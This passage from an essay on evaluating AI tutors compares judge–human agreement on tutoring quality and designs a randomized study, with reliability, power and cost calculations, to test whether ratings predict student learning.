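Judges seem to be most reliable at detecting when a tutor gives away the answer too early. In *SocraticRepair* (2026), a test of programming tutors, a model judge and a computer science student scored the same 40 replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for giving away the answer too early and 0.81 for technical correctness. It was lowest, at 0.66, for whether the feedback adapted to the student. With only one human rater and 40 replies, the exact figures are uncertain.

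The English teachers likewise agreed more about whether a comment was factually correct than about its overall quality. In *StudentBench*, students disputed fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred (rank correlation 0.77). This suggests that the experts' ratings reflected something students also noticed, though disputes don't measure learning gains.

It is reasonable to use ratings to rule out a bad tutor, but much less clear that they can show which of two good tutors is better. The best models make few obvious mistakes, and the remaining differences between them are in the qualities that judges rate least reliably.

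### A study that would settle the question

A proper test would need an exam score, a tutoring rating and a measured learning gain for each of many AI tutors. The researchers would fix the exam scores and ratings first, so that nobody could adjust a rubric to fit the results. Then they would assign students to tutors at random and test them without help before the tutoring, just after it and a few weeks later, using new problems each time. For each tutor *j*, they could then estimate

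$$\text{gain}_j = a + b\,\text{exam}_j + c\,\text{rating}_j + \text{error}_j$$

If *c* is clearly above zero, ratings help predict learning even among tutors with the same exam score. If only *b* is clearly above zero, the exam score predicts learning and ratings add nothing to that prediction.

Exam scores and ratings often rise together, which would make *b* and *c* hard to separate. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving each model several prompts, since a prompt can change a model's tutoring rating but not its exam score. Twelve models with three prompts each would make 36 tutors. The researchers would still learn less about exam scores than about ratings, because there would be only 12 different exam scores.

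The number of students depends on how much the tutors really differ. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of their true average gains and *s* the standard deviation due to luck. The reliability of the measured gains is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

In *StudentBench*, *τ* was probably about 0.6 points and *s* about 1.2, so the reliability was about 0.2. Raising it to 0.8 would mean reducing *s* to 0.3, which would take 16 times as many students, or about 2,600 per tutor. If the study included weaker models and poor prompts, *τ* might be 2 points, and about 235 students per tutor would be enough for a reliability of 0.8.

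If the true correlation between ratings and learning is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.8, the study would need about 37 tutors for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. That would require roughly 8,700 students and cost $435,000 at *StudentBench*'s rate of $50 per session. If the study included only leading models with good prompts, it would need about 96,000 students and cost $4.8 million.

The cheaper study could show whether ratings separate good tutors from bad ones, but a school choosing between two leading models would need the more expensive study. Researchers would also have to repeat either study once developers began training models on the ratings, because ratings that predicted learning before that training might not predict it afterwards.
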